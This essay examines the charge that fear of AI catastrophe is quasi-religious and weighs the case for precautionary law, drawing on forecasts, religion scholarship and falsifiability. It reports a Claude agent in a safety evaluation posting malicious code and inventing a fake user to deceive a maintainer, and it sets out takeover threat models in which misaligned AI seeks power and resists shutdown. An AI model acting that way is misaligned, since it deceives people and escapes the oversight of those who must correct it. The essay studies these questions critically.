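# The charge that AI catastrophic risk is a quasi-religious belief, and the case for precautionary law

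## What is being disputed

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence believe that it could kill most of humanity or take control of the world from humans, possibly within a few years. Critics say that this belief resembles religious prophecy, that nobody can give a defensible probability for such a catastrophe, and that the belief is therefore a poor basis for law. For a long time the argument interested mainly philosophers and people on a few internet forums. It now concerns legislatures, several of which have passed or debated laws on the most capable AI systems, partly out of fear of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

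### The danger, and the words for it

The feared events are of two main kinds. In one, people build AI systems more capable than themselves, the systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them, and people can no longer stop them. In the other, someone deliberately uses an AI system to kill a great many people, for example with an engineered virus. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, call the unintended goals "misalignment" and the deliberate harm "misuse". They add slower, "systemic" harms that no single person or machine causes, such as a gradual concentration of power.

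The worry about unintended goals starts from how developers train these systems. In one common technique, people rate a system's answers and the developers adjust the system until it earns higher ratings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that a system can give answers people like without pursuing the intended goals, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

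In December 2026, people run the strongest AI systems as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans, writes and runs programs, and works through obstacles with little supervision. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that systems from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and that outside researchers used Anthropic's model, Claude, to reach OpenAI's internal code. Field writes that during a British government safety evaluation, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site and then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. None of these events amounts to the catastrophe in dispute, but much of the disagreement is about whether they point towards one.

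An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Permanent tyranny would count as such a loss even if everyone survived. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm short of extinction, but writers differ on how large. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people, and they count everyone affected, not only those killed. One of their historical examples, the 1918 influenza, killed 50 to 100 million people and would fall below their threshold if only deaths counted. Statutes tend to set far lower thresholds, so the word "catastrophic" means little without a stated threshold.

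An existential catastrophe differs from other catastrophes in that nobody can rebuild or write better rules afterwards. Some researchers conclude that even unlikely paths to such an outcome deserve attention now. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that others would weigh these risks against present harms differently.

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. A bottle of bleach is a hazard in any house, but the risk depends on whether a toddler can reach it. An AI model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen is also a hazard, and testers might establish that it has this ability even if they have no idea how many people would use it.

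*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among people who discuss AI safety online, and chief executives and newspapers now use it too. Published estimates range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first institutes to study the problem). Two people who give the same figure may still disagree, because one may mean extinction by 2035 and the other may mean a loss of control at any time if nobody slows AI development.

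### Where a probability comes from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three known ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability estimate.

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. A motor insurer who wants to know how likely a twenty-year-old driver is to crash this year looks up what share of drivers that age crashed in earlier years. This method needs a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to base an estimate on, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI extinction has none.

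Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a tested model. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has run a simulation of the atmosphere and compared thousands of its earlier outputs with the rain that fell. The 70% figure is credible because of that record.

That leaves personal judgement, which yields a *subjective probability*: a number for a person's degree of belief. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of someone who sees a 50% chance that a meeting will waste their time. That person is reporting how confident they feel given the agenda and the guest list, without consulting any record of past meetings. The essay argues that every p(doom) is a number of this sort, and the theory behind such numbers requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. This is a weak test, because someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe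 at 1% and the chance of avoiding one at 99% passes it, and so does someone who swaps the two figures. A personal judgement may still be good, but other people have no obvious way to tell.

If none of these methods gives a trustworthy number, we face *Knightian uncertainty*, in which nobody can assign well-founded probabilities to the outcomes. The term is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished gambles with known odds, such as roulette, from ventures whose odds no one can work out. Founding a business to sell something nobody has sold before is closer to the second kind. Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that the distinction holds up, since a person can always be pressed to name the odds at which they would bet. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) writes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes and that expert guesses may be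 the best evidence available, but that policymakers need not ask for those guesses as probabilities.

### Three claims that people run together

The critics make three separate claims. The *religion claim* is that belief in AI catastrophe is religious in kind. The *no-number claim* is that nobody can give the risk a defensible probability. The *no-law claim* is that legislators cannot, or should not, act against a danger that nobody can quantify. A speaker can easily move from one claim to the next, but any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

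Each of the three claims can be true without the other two, as the example of a village below an old dam shows. In the first case, the villagers believe that a river god will break the dam. Engineers, who have records of hundreds of similar dams, put the chance of failure at one in two hundred a year, and the council may order repairs whether or not anyone knows the odds. Only the religion claim holds. In the second case, nobody believes in a river god, but the dam is one of a kind and its drawings burned long ago. No engineer will give a figure, yet the council lawfully, and perhaps wisely, orders the water lowered. Only the no-number claim holds. In the third case, the national constitution forbids any safety order without an agreed probability. The no-law claim is then true throughout the country, even in a village with no river god and excellent records, where the rule doesn't prevent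 safety orders because engineers can agree on a probability.

The example also shows that the critics' conclusion, "Do not legislate against AI catastrophe", follows from the no-number and no-law claims together, without the religion claim. The religion claim can weaken testimony. If people expect an AI apocalypse for reasons unconnected with evidence, the fact that many of them expect it counts for less. But people's reasons for expecting a disaster don't affect how likely it is, whether the disaster is an AI catastrophe or the failure of the dam in the example.

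Defenders of precautionary law reply that a resemblance to religion proves nothing about the danger, and that a harm this large justifies protective rules even if its probability is small or unknown. They appeal to the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm.

### From one sentence to a quarrel in Congress

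On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which is presumably one reason so many people could sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, added a precautionary argument that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either, so it was not too early to set up safeguards.

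In 2024 the argument reached California's legislature, which passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after a bitter fight.

The latest round of this dispute began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026). Coxon's complaint was narrower than many of the headlines. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher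 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, not fake.

Two senior colleagues who had not resigned then backed him in public. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10% and conceded that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads related work there, said that more senior employees are generally more worried.

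Critics were suspicious almost immediately, saying that frightening talk excites investors and invites rules that only rich incumbents can afford to follow. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the affair a "psy op", according to Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026). The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that some of the first accounts to spread the post belonged to people in funding networks whose donors also hold stakes in Anthropic. By then dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, were calling for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence outright.

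The financial charge looks weak against Coxon himself, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. His leaving does not clear the colleagues who stayed. It also does not answer the religion claim, because nobody doubts that believers are sincere. The two criticisms conflict, since a person who spreads a prophecy to raise a share price does not sincerely believe it.

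Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, does not choose between them. By mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were urging a slowdown, and, surprisingly, so was Musk. Lennard calls their warnings "millenarian", finds "theological overtones" in the 2023 statement too, and objects that, whatever the executives believe, such talk distracts from harms AI already causes. The Axios journalists called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but in the same passage urged members of Congress to take note of them. They accepted something very like the no-number claim and rejected the no-law claim. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, have no objection to forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic exercise. They object only to using the resulting numbers in public policy, which leaves open whether a law could rest on other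 grounds.

### How far apart informed people are

Two months after Coxon's post, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings, ran AI safety at a United States government institute, and had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said, on joining, that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He began the first lecture with the point he thought mattered most, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

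Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano on what an AI takeover would mean. AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen opposing the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. But he thinks even a takeover that killed nobody would end human self-determination, and if it were permanent, it would fit the definition of an existential catastrophe.

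He told the audience that takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen on a podcast (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave one chance in three of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down, and put the risk of takeover over that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. A steady 10% a year comes to about 27% over three years. His coin-flip estimate therefore reflects the assumption of an unrestrained race or a belief that the yearly risk will climb, and probably both, since he also said that much of the risk lies further in the future.

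His most quoted remark, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, is also weaker than it sounds. The most likely cause of death can still account for a minority of deaths. Cancer, for example, is the leading cause of death in Canada but accounts for only about a quarter of deaths. Wells therefore goes beyond the remark by saying that AI "will probably kill most of us".

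In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker stands by his description of most AI doom scenarios as "preposterous". He also declines a public debate with Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker followed the letter with a longer essay in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He questions whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, and where such exact-sounding odds come from. He does not think AI is harmless, and the letter appeared under a line granting that AI's dangers are real.

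Many people hold views in between. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He also gives Coxon a limited defense against the smears. Marcus says that Coxon's three years inside the two companies put him in a good position to report what people there think, but that some of what he says about the technology is speculation or outside his expertise.

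## Comparisons between AI doom and religious belief

Scholars of religion had been comparing talk about AI with religious prophecy for almost two decades when Lennard heard "theological overtones" in the extinction statement. They first applied the comparison to people who looked forward to superintelligent machines and only later to people who fear them, though it fits the first group much better.

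### From heaven to the Mind Fire

Strictly speaking, an *apocalypse* is a text in which God reveals something hidden, usually how history will end. A *millenarian* movement expects an upheaval to replace the present order with a perfect one.

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared early Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular science books about robots. The ancient believers felt like strangers in the world, longed for a heavenly one and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, detail the parallels in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec and Kurzweil lament slow, mortal brains much as the ancients lamented a fallen world. Their heaven is a universe full of computation, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", and people get there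 by uploading their minds into machines. The order of events also matches. Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before it is destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created, while in the robot books technology makes a paradise on earth before doing away with biological life.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas closely resemble those in the ancient religious texts, but both men wanted the present world to end and were not warning against it. Someone who fears extinction by AI also expects that end, but expects no heaven or new body afterward, and expects to die alongside the people who don't share the fear. This fear lacks the consolation that made the end worth waiting for in the ancient texts.

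Scholars who make the comparison do not use it to judge the technology. Geraci and Robinson call promoting immortal uploaded minds "religious work", which describes what the promoters are doing. They add that humanity's fate really will be open if machines come to think a thousand times faster than people.

### Extending the comparison to fear

Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, argued in an essay for the same 2019 symposium that anxiety underlies both the hopeful and the fearful visions of AI. She took the argument further in September 2026, in a debate with Steven Croft, a former bishop of Oxford. The Religion Media Centre, a British organisation that briefs journalists, hosted the debate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Future* (Bowring, 2026) introduced the event by citing warnings that AI could kill off humanity within the decade.

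The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the two said. Singler compared the Rapture, in which God lifts the chosen up to heaven, with the technological singularity, when machines overtake human intelligence and people perhaps merge with them. In her comparison, superintelligence replaces God as the agent of salvation. She thought extinction stories have the same structure because they also imagine a new order replacing the old one. Prophets of doom also criticised how their neighbours lived, and Singler thinks AI doom can serve as a similar moral warning. She asked why people keep describing AI's future as either salvation or annihilation, but did not conclude that AI is safe.

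Croft replied that the danger deserves attention whatever language people use for it. He had dealt with AI in the House of Lords and complained that politicians had failed for a decade to take warnings seriously. But the effects he listed, on war, health care, education and human relationships, are already under way, and none of them is extinction. His reply shows that people can use apocalyptic language about something real, but not that AI will cause extinction. Singler had not denied that it might.

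The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace both the hope and the fear about AI to seven overlapping schools of thought, for which they coined the acronym "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of several of these hope technology will carry humanity past its biological limits. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and rationalism here means the community around the internet forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI "boosters" and "doomers" both come from these schools. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the pair's joint paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres argue in it that the values behind the race to build artificial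 general intelligence (AGI, a system about as versatile as a human mind) descend from Anglo-American eugenics.

This claim is about where the ideas came from, and it applies to some individuals more than others. Globaia, which publishes a simplified guide to the paper, cautions that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. The paper also offers little support to anyone who wants AI left alone. Gebru and Torres reject the doomers' philosophy, but according to Jaiswal (2025), they also object in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined.

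### How well the parallels fit

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, offers the most detailed template for the comparison. A millenarian story begins with a soiled world, followed by a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, rescue by some higher power, and finally utopia. In Thelot's AI version, the prophecy is that machines will free us from our mortal bodies, and the threat is that a superintelligence without human values will destroy us. This combines a prophecy made by optimists with a threat described by pessimists. Some people believe both, but many who fear AI don't want to leave their bodies.

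The parallel with religion that is easiest to find in what researchers say, including in Christiano's forecasts, is the expectation of a coming break in history. The usual argument for a sudden break is the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which machines good enough to design better machines start a chain reaction. That argument may be wrong, but it describes a mechanism, and people can look for signs of it by tracking how much AI research is now done by AI. Other feared catastrophes don't involve such a break. A terrorist with an engineered virus needs only a competent AI assistant, and the slow concentration of power that Grey and Segerie describe could take decades.

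The religious idea of a choice between salvation and annihilation fits the views of some well-known figures, including Yudkowsky, and company leaders invite the comparison when they promise abundance and warn of extinction in the same interview. But it doesn't fit the wider range of opinion well. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks it probably won't happen, and may not expect anything like paradise if it doesn't. The AI takeover Christiano describes might kill nobody, and Marcus expects serious harm but no extinction by 2030.

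In Thelot's comparison, the superintelligence is a transcendent agent like the Antichrist, a persuasive deceiver who mimics goodness. But researchers have more ordinary reasons to worry about deception, such as the Claude agent that invented a second user during a British government evaluation. Christiano compared the machines' power to that of the US military, which is overwhelming but not supernatural. The parallel with religion is strongest in "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence, knowing how much good it will do, might punish people who had failed to help create it, torturing simulated copies of them for ever. The punishment resembles hell, and the reasoning is related to Pascal's wager. But Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on the forum, and it implies that people should build superintelligence faster, which is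 the opposite of what people who fear AI ask of legislators.

The last comparison is to a religious elect who know the truth. Critics have their strongest evidence here, because the people most worried about AI often do share friends, funders and jargon. But Hinton came to the worry from outside that circle. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* quotes him as saying "We're trying to wake people up", so that the public will press politicians to act. A preacher might say the same, so the difference, if there is one, is whether an outsider can check the reasons for the warning.

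Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists interviewed on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, using several language models to break the arguments into premises. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about values. For instance, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, which are questions that evidence can bear on. The stated case for AI doom does not rest on revelation, though a guest could also give causal arguments for a religious conviction, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone believes what they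 say.

### Andreessen's argument

The best-known version of the cult charge comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm puts money into AI companies. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports his reason for writing a 7,000-word essay that June: a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. From the essay itself, Andreessen (2023), and the summary in Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), one can reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

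1. AI is mathematics and code, which people build, own and control.
2. Only living things, which evolution has shaped to compete for survival, want anything.
3. AI is not alive, so it will never want to kill us.
4. People who fear that it will have no testable hypothesis.
5. Some of them profit from restrictions on AI, and the sincere ones belong to a "millenarian apocalypse cult".
6. Therefore their beliefs should not determine the law.

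The first three steps are an argument about AI, and step 2 is the weak one. A chess program wants nothing, in Andreessen's sense, but it can still capture its opponent's queen. People fear a system that competently pursues a goal nobody meant it to have, and such a system could harm those in its way whether or not it has desires. Step 1 assumes that people will control AI, which is the point in dispute. Neither step rules out misuse, in which a person wants to kill and uses AI to do it.

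Step 4 is a separate and more serious complaint. *Why AI Will Save the World*, in the version on Andreessen Horowitz's site, asks, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" Whether the theory has an answer depends on the theory itself, not on any fact about cults. The same question applies to the essay's own claim that AI will save the world.

Step 5 is based on an old idea about Prohibition in the United States. Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers wanted one because it gave them the market. Andreessen sorts his opponents into these two groups, which lets him avoid accusing the same person of both fanaticism and greed. His evidence of fanaticism includes talk of airstrikes on data centres, which comes from Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*. Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce an international ban, by force if necessary, which is an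 extreme policy but not a call for private violence.

More importantly, the cult charge in step 5 depends on steps 1 to 3. If those steps worked, we would need to explain why so many clever people believe something false, and a cult would be one explanation. If they fail, no false belief has been established for the cult charge to explain. The charge can't make up for their failure, because a cult can be right about a particular danger.

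### Treating the worried as a religious community

Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of American religion at Yale Law School, makes a more careful case in *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, 2025). Scholars of religion have largely given up trying to define it, but American courts still have to because the Constitution treats religion differently from everything else. May therefore borrows a test from *Malnak v. Yogi*, a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation, in which Judge Arlin Adams asked whether a belief system addresses ultimate questions, offers comprehensive answers, and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy.

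May applies the test to effective altruism and rationalism. Their ultimate questions concern the fate of humanity and whether our universe is a computer simulation, as May says many effective altruists believe. The evidence for comprehensiveness is a shared canon that includes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. May admits that rituals are harder to find. The best candidate is a pledge to give ten per cent of one's income to effective charities, the same share as a Christian tithe.

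If a court accepted all of this, it would have found that effective altruism is a religion, which is different from finding that fear of AI is a religious belief. Pacifism is a doctrine for Quakers, but many other people oppose a particular war after reading the casualty figures. Similarly, Hinton can think AI is dangerous without taking the pledge or thinking about simulations. The items that best satisfy the test for religion are the least relevant to the case for AI risk.

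The policy May recommends is also milder than the article's title suggests. May wants legislators to know these people's background but still listen to them, as they listen to Catholic bioethicists, whose contributions May calls vital. May worries about "capture", in which a single community staffs the university centres, sits on company boards and supplies the experts. One grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, paid student organisers up to $80,000 a year. A *New York Times* podcast described Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI to warn about AI, as an "AI researcher" and did not mention his ties to effective altruism.

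These are good reasons for disclosure and for a wider choice of witnesses, but they would apply equally if the community were not religious at all. May also appeals to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that laws need justifications all citizens can share. That standard applies to the reasons people give for a law, and "this model can coach a novice through making a pathogen" is a reason that religious and nonreligious people can check in the same way. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Supreme Court also held that a statute does not become unconstitutional merely because it coincides with religious teaching. So even if May's comparison with religion is entirely right, it doesn't follow that there should be no precautionary law.

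### What a resemblance can establish

Thelot does draw the stronger conclusion that policymakers can give the warnings less weight because the AI story has the same shape as older prophecies. Thelot finds the warnings interesting mainly for the old fears they express. But one of Thelot's own examples of a secular story with a rescue from above is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Astronomers track real asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Since the same story shape fits a danger that people can measure with a telescope, having that shape is no sign that a danger is imaginary.

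The Big Bang theory also resembled a religious belief. Georges Lemaître, the physicist who proposed that the universe began in a hot, dense state, was a Catholic priest. Fred Hoyle, who favoured a universe without a beginning, disliked how much the theory resembled Genesis. The theory was right despite the resemblance, as astronomers concluded after they detected radiation from the early universe in the 1960s.

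A belief's origin can still weaken testimony for it. Someone's ten years on LessWrong are a fair reason to discount their unsupported p(doom), but not to discount a test result they publish along with their method.

The parallels fit AI optimism at least as well, which is unsurprising given where Geraci found them. Andreessen published a manifesto for "techno-optimism" four months after his essay on the doomsday cult. The Genetic Literacy Project likened its many "We believe" sentences to a catechism, and Fortune (2023) discussed it alongside the investor Masayoshi Son's talk of a new "superhuman". According to May, the investor Peter Thiel suggested in a series of lectures in 2025 that the Antichrist would resemble Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. This is an explicitly religious argument against restricting AI. A legislator who ignored everyone with a religious style would have to ignore both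 camps, and would still have to answer the original question.

Secular warnings about nuclear war and climate change also have the same form: a coming disaster, experts who see it first, and a demand that people change while there is time. The nuclear case is especially awkward for the critics because the warning came from both religious and secular people. May recalls that American evangelicals regularly predicted a nuclear war before Christ's return, and that in 1951 Billy Graham said the world had two years left. Graham was wrong about the date and drew his reasons partly from scripture, but the bombs existed, and governments were sensible to negotiate treaties about them.

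### The record of failed doomsdays

The comparison can also be used more empirically. People have been predicting the end of the world for two thousand years, and the list Thelot cites has more than 200 entries. Every prediction whose date has passed has failed, so by simple induction the next will fail too.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, relies on this induction from past false alarms but points out that nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out. Suppose there were a thousand inhabited planets, and prophets of extinction were often right on some of them. On every planet that still had historians, they would find an unbroken record of false alarms. The record would look the same on dangerous planets as on safe ones, so the historians couldn't use it to work out which kind they lived on.

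This goes too far if it means that we can learn nothing from our survival. Had each of 200 predictions of extinction carried an independent 5% chance of coming true, the chance of humanity surviving them all would be about 1 in 28,500. It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that the prophets had no real insight. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own survival, but the disagreement matters less here because most failed prophecies did not predict extinction. People would still be alive to record the Rapture, a great flood or the return of Christ, so the failure of those prophecies counts fully as evidence against the prophets.

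Failed doomsday predictions count against the method that produced them. People who calculate dates from the Book of Daniel have an appalling record, and nobody should trust the next such calculation, but that record is little evidence against a forecast reached in another way. A ninety-year-old woman whose relatives have wrongly predicted her death every winter for ten years can ignore their next prediction, but she should still take seriously a scan that shows a tumour. Whether AI warnings are more like the relatives' predictions or the scan is a dispute about the reference class. Past failures can't settle it, because counting them against AI warnings already assumes that the warnings belong in the same class.

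The student recognizes this and proposes a test. A group that predicts catastrophe must show how its prediction differs from the failed ones and why the difference makes it credible. Climate scientists pass this test because 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 all correctly projected warming, and ten matched the observed rate. The student argues that AI researchers fail it because they have promised too much for decades. A British government report criticized the field for this in 1973, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million ended in 1992 having achieved little.

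Half of this verdict is now out of date. Early researchers expected too much of the machines, which weakened any warning that depended on powerful AI arriving. Since then, progress has tended to exceed expectations. According to The Korea Daily, Croft told the London debate that the speed of progress has surprised even the companies. The other half of the verdict still holds, because predictions of AI catastrophe have nothing like the climate models' record of checked predictions. Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions, and this unreliability supports the no-number claim but does not mean the danger is small.

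### What would show that the belief is held religiously

Religious imagery and tithing are irrelevant to whether people who warn of AI catastrophe are reliable. Their testimony would be less credible if they kept their belief whatever happened. This is a poor definition of religion, since religious people often change their minds and secular people often refuse to, but critics need to show it if the comparison is to discredit the warnings.

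Geraci and Robinson give the example of the Panacea Society in Bedford, the town where the 2019 symposium's authors had met. The society's founder announced in 1919 that she was the daughter of God. Its members believed that a sealed box of prophecies contained the secret of lasting peace, and they campaigned for England's bishops to gather in Bedford and open it. The bishops ignored them, so the members' belief about the box was never tested. The last member was still waiting for Christ to return when she died in 2012.

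The most famous study of disappointed believers is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted a great flood for December 1954 and said that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the group believed more firmly and started looking for converts. Writers have cited this as proof that a failed prophecy strengthens faith. In a 2025 article based on the researchers' newly unsealed papers, Thomas Kelly concluded that the central story is false. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon fell apart. He also found that the researchers had meddled badly, with Riecken posing as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the case shows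 that some apocalyptic believers can learn from failure, and critics should stop using it as a model for other groups.

People who fear AI have revised their views in public. Hinton long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but said in 2023 that he no longer thought so. Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", because progress looked slower than in the scenario.

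Kokotajlo postponed his predicted date two years before it arrived, citing observations that anyone could dispute, and the change made his warning less urgent. A sceptic will answer that prophets move their dates too. The followers of the American preacher William Miller did so in 1844, but because the earlier date had passed. When the last date passed as well, some of them decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven.

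Whether people change their minds about the catastrophe itself is a harder test than whether they revise their dates. Around 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would be good. Within a few years he had abandoned that assumption. He changed his mind because of arguments rather than anything he had observed, and he became more alarmed. When researchers brought worried and unworried forecasters together to argue, few on either side shifted much. That stubbornness counts equally against the testimony of both sides.

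### The marketing charge

The suspicion that frightening talk is good for business, raised in response to Coxon's post, also extends to predictions of AI doom in general. Religion News Service cites the science writer Adam Becker, who argues that predictions of doom serve the same interests as predictions of paradise, even when the person making them is sincere.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all such stories "clearly false". He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is hardly neutral, but much of his evidence is documented. Many academics with no company ties share the worry. So do people who gave up a great deal of money to say so, such as Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Hinton is a less clear example than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google for ten years before he left and began to warn the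 public full-time.

Alexander's strongest evidence concerns Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which developers neglected safety. He can't have invented the fear to sell a product he didn't yet have. Alexander adds that inventing it would be a remarkably stupid plot, and the call in Congress for a ban on superintelligence tends to support him.

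All this shows that companies didn't invent the fear, but not that they never exploit it. A company that believes in the danger may also prefer the kind of rule that hurts its rivals most. Geraci points to a narrower incentive. He told a reporter, in an article carried by The Journal, that nobody made much money from the dream of thinking machines twenty years ago, whereas now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". That is a reason to be wary when Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that AGI is close. It is a much weaker reason to doubt him when he says that it could be lethal, since few investors will pay extra for a product that might kill them.

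## Whether the theory behind the risk can be tested

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper used this idea in the 1930s to separate science from doctrines such as astrology, whose followers can explain any outcome. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis was therefore fair, and whether the theory meets it depends on which part one tests.

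Nobody can usefully test the prediction that AI will cause human extinction. The claim that AI could kill everyone is about what is possible, so no number of safe years can refute it. A dated prediction, such as "AI will kill everyone by 2030", can be refuted, but only by waiting, and if it is true nobody will be alive to record the result. Adding a probability doesn't help, because someone who puts the chance at 20% also thinks humanity will probably survive, so survival wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong.

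Scientists who study nuclear winter have the same difficulty, because they can't run an experiment to see whether smoke from burning cities would darken the sky and ruin harvests. But their prediction depends on smaller claims, including that sunlight heats the smoke and lifts it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. In 2017, smoke from wildfires in British Columbia rose this way. That supports one step of the theory but doesn't show how many cities would burn in a nuclear war.

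### The argument in four steps

The theory of a takeover by misaligned AI has similar parts:

1. AI systems become more capable until they surpass people at the things that decide who is in control, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. The goals these systems end up with can differ from those their designers intended.
3. Power helps with most goals, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off.
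4. People may fail to correct the system in time.

Steps 2 and 4 are very weak as they stand. A single system with a single unintended goal makes step 2 true, and almost nobody would deny that correction *may* fail. A catastrophe requires more, namely that wrong goals persist in very capable systems and that correction does fail. Those stronger claims are the ones worth testing. (Deliberate misuse needs neither step 2 nor step 3, so refuting them would not remove that danger.)

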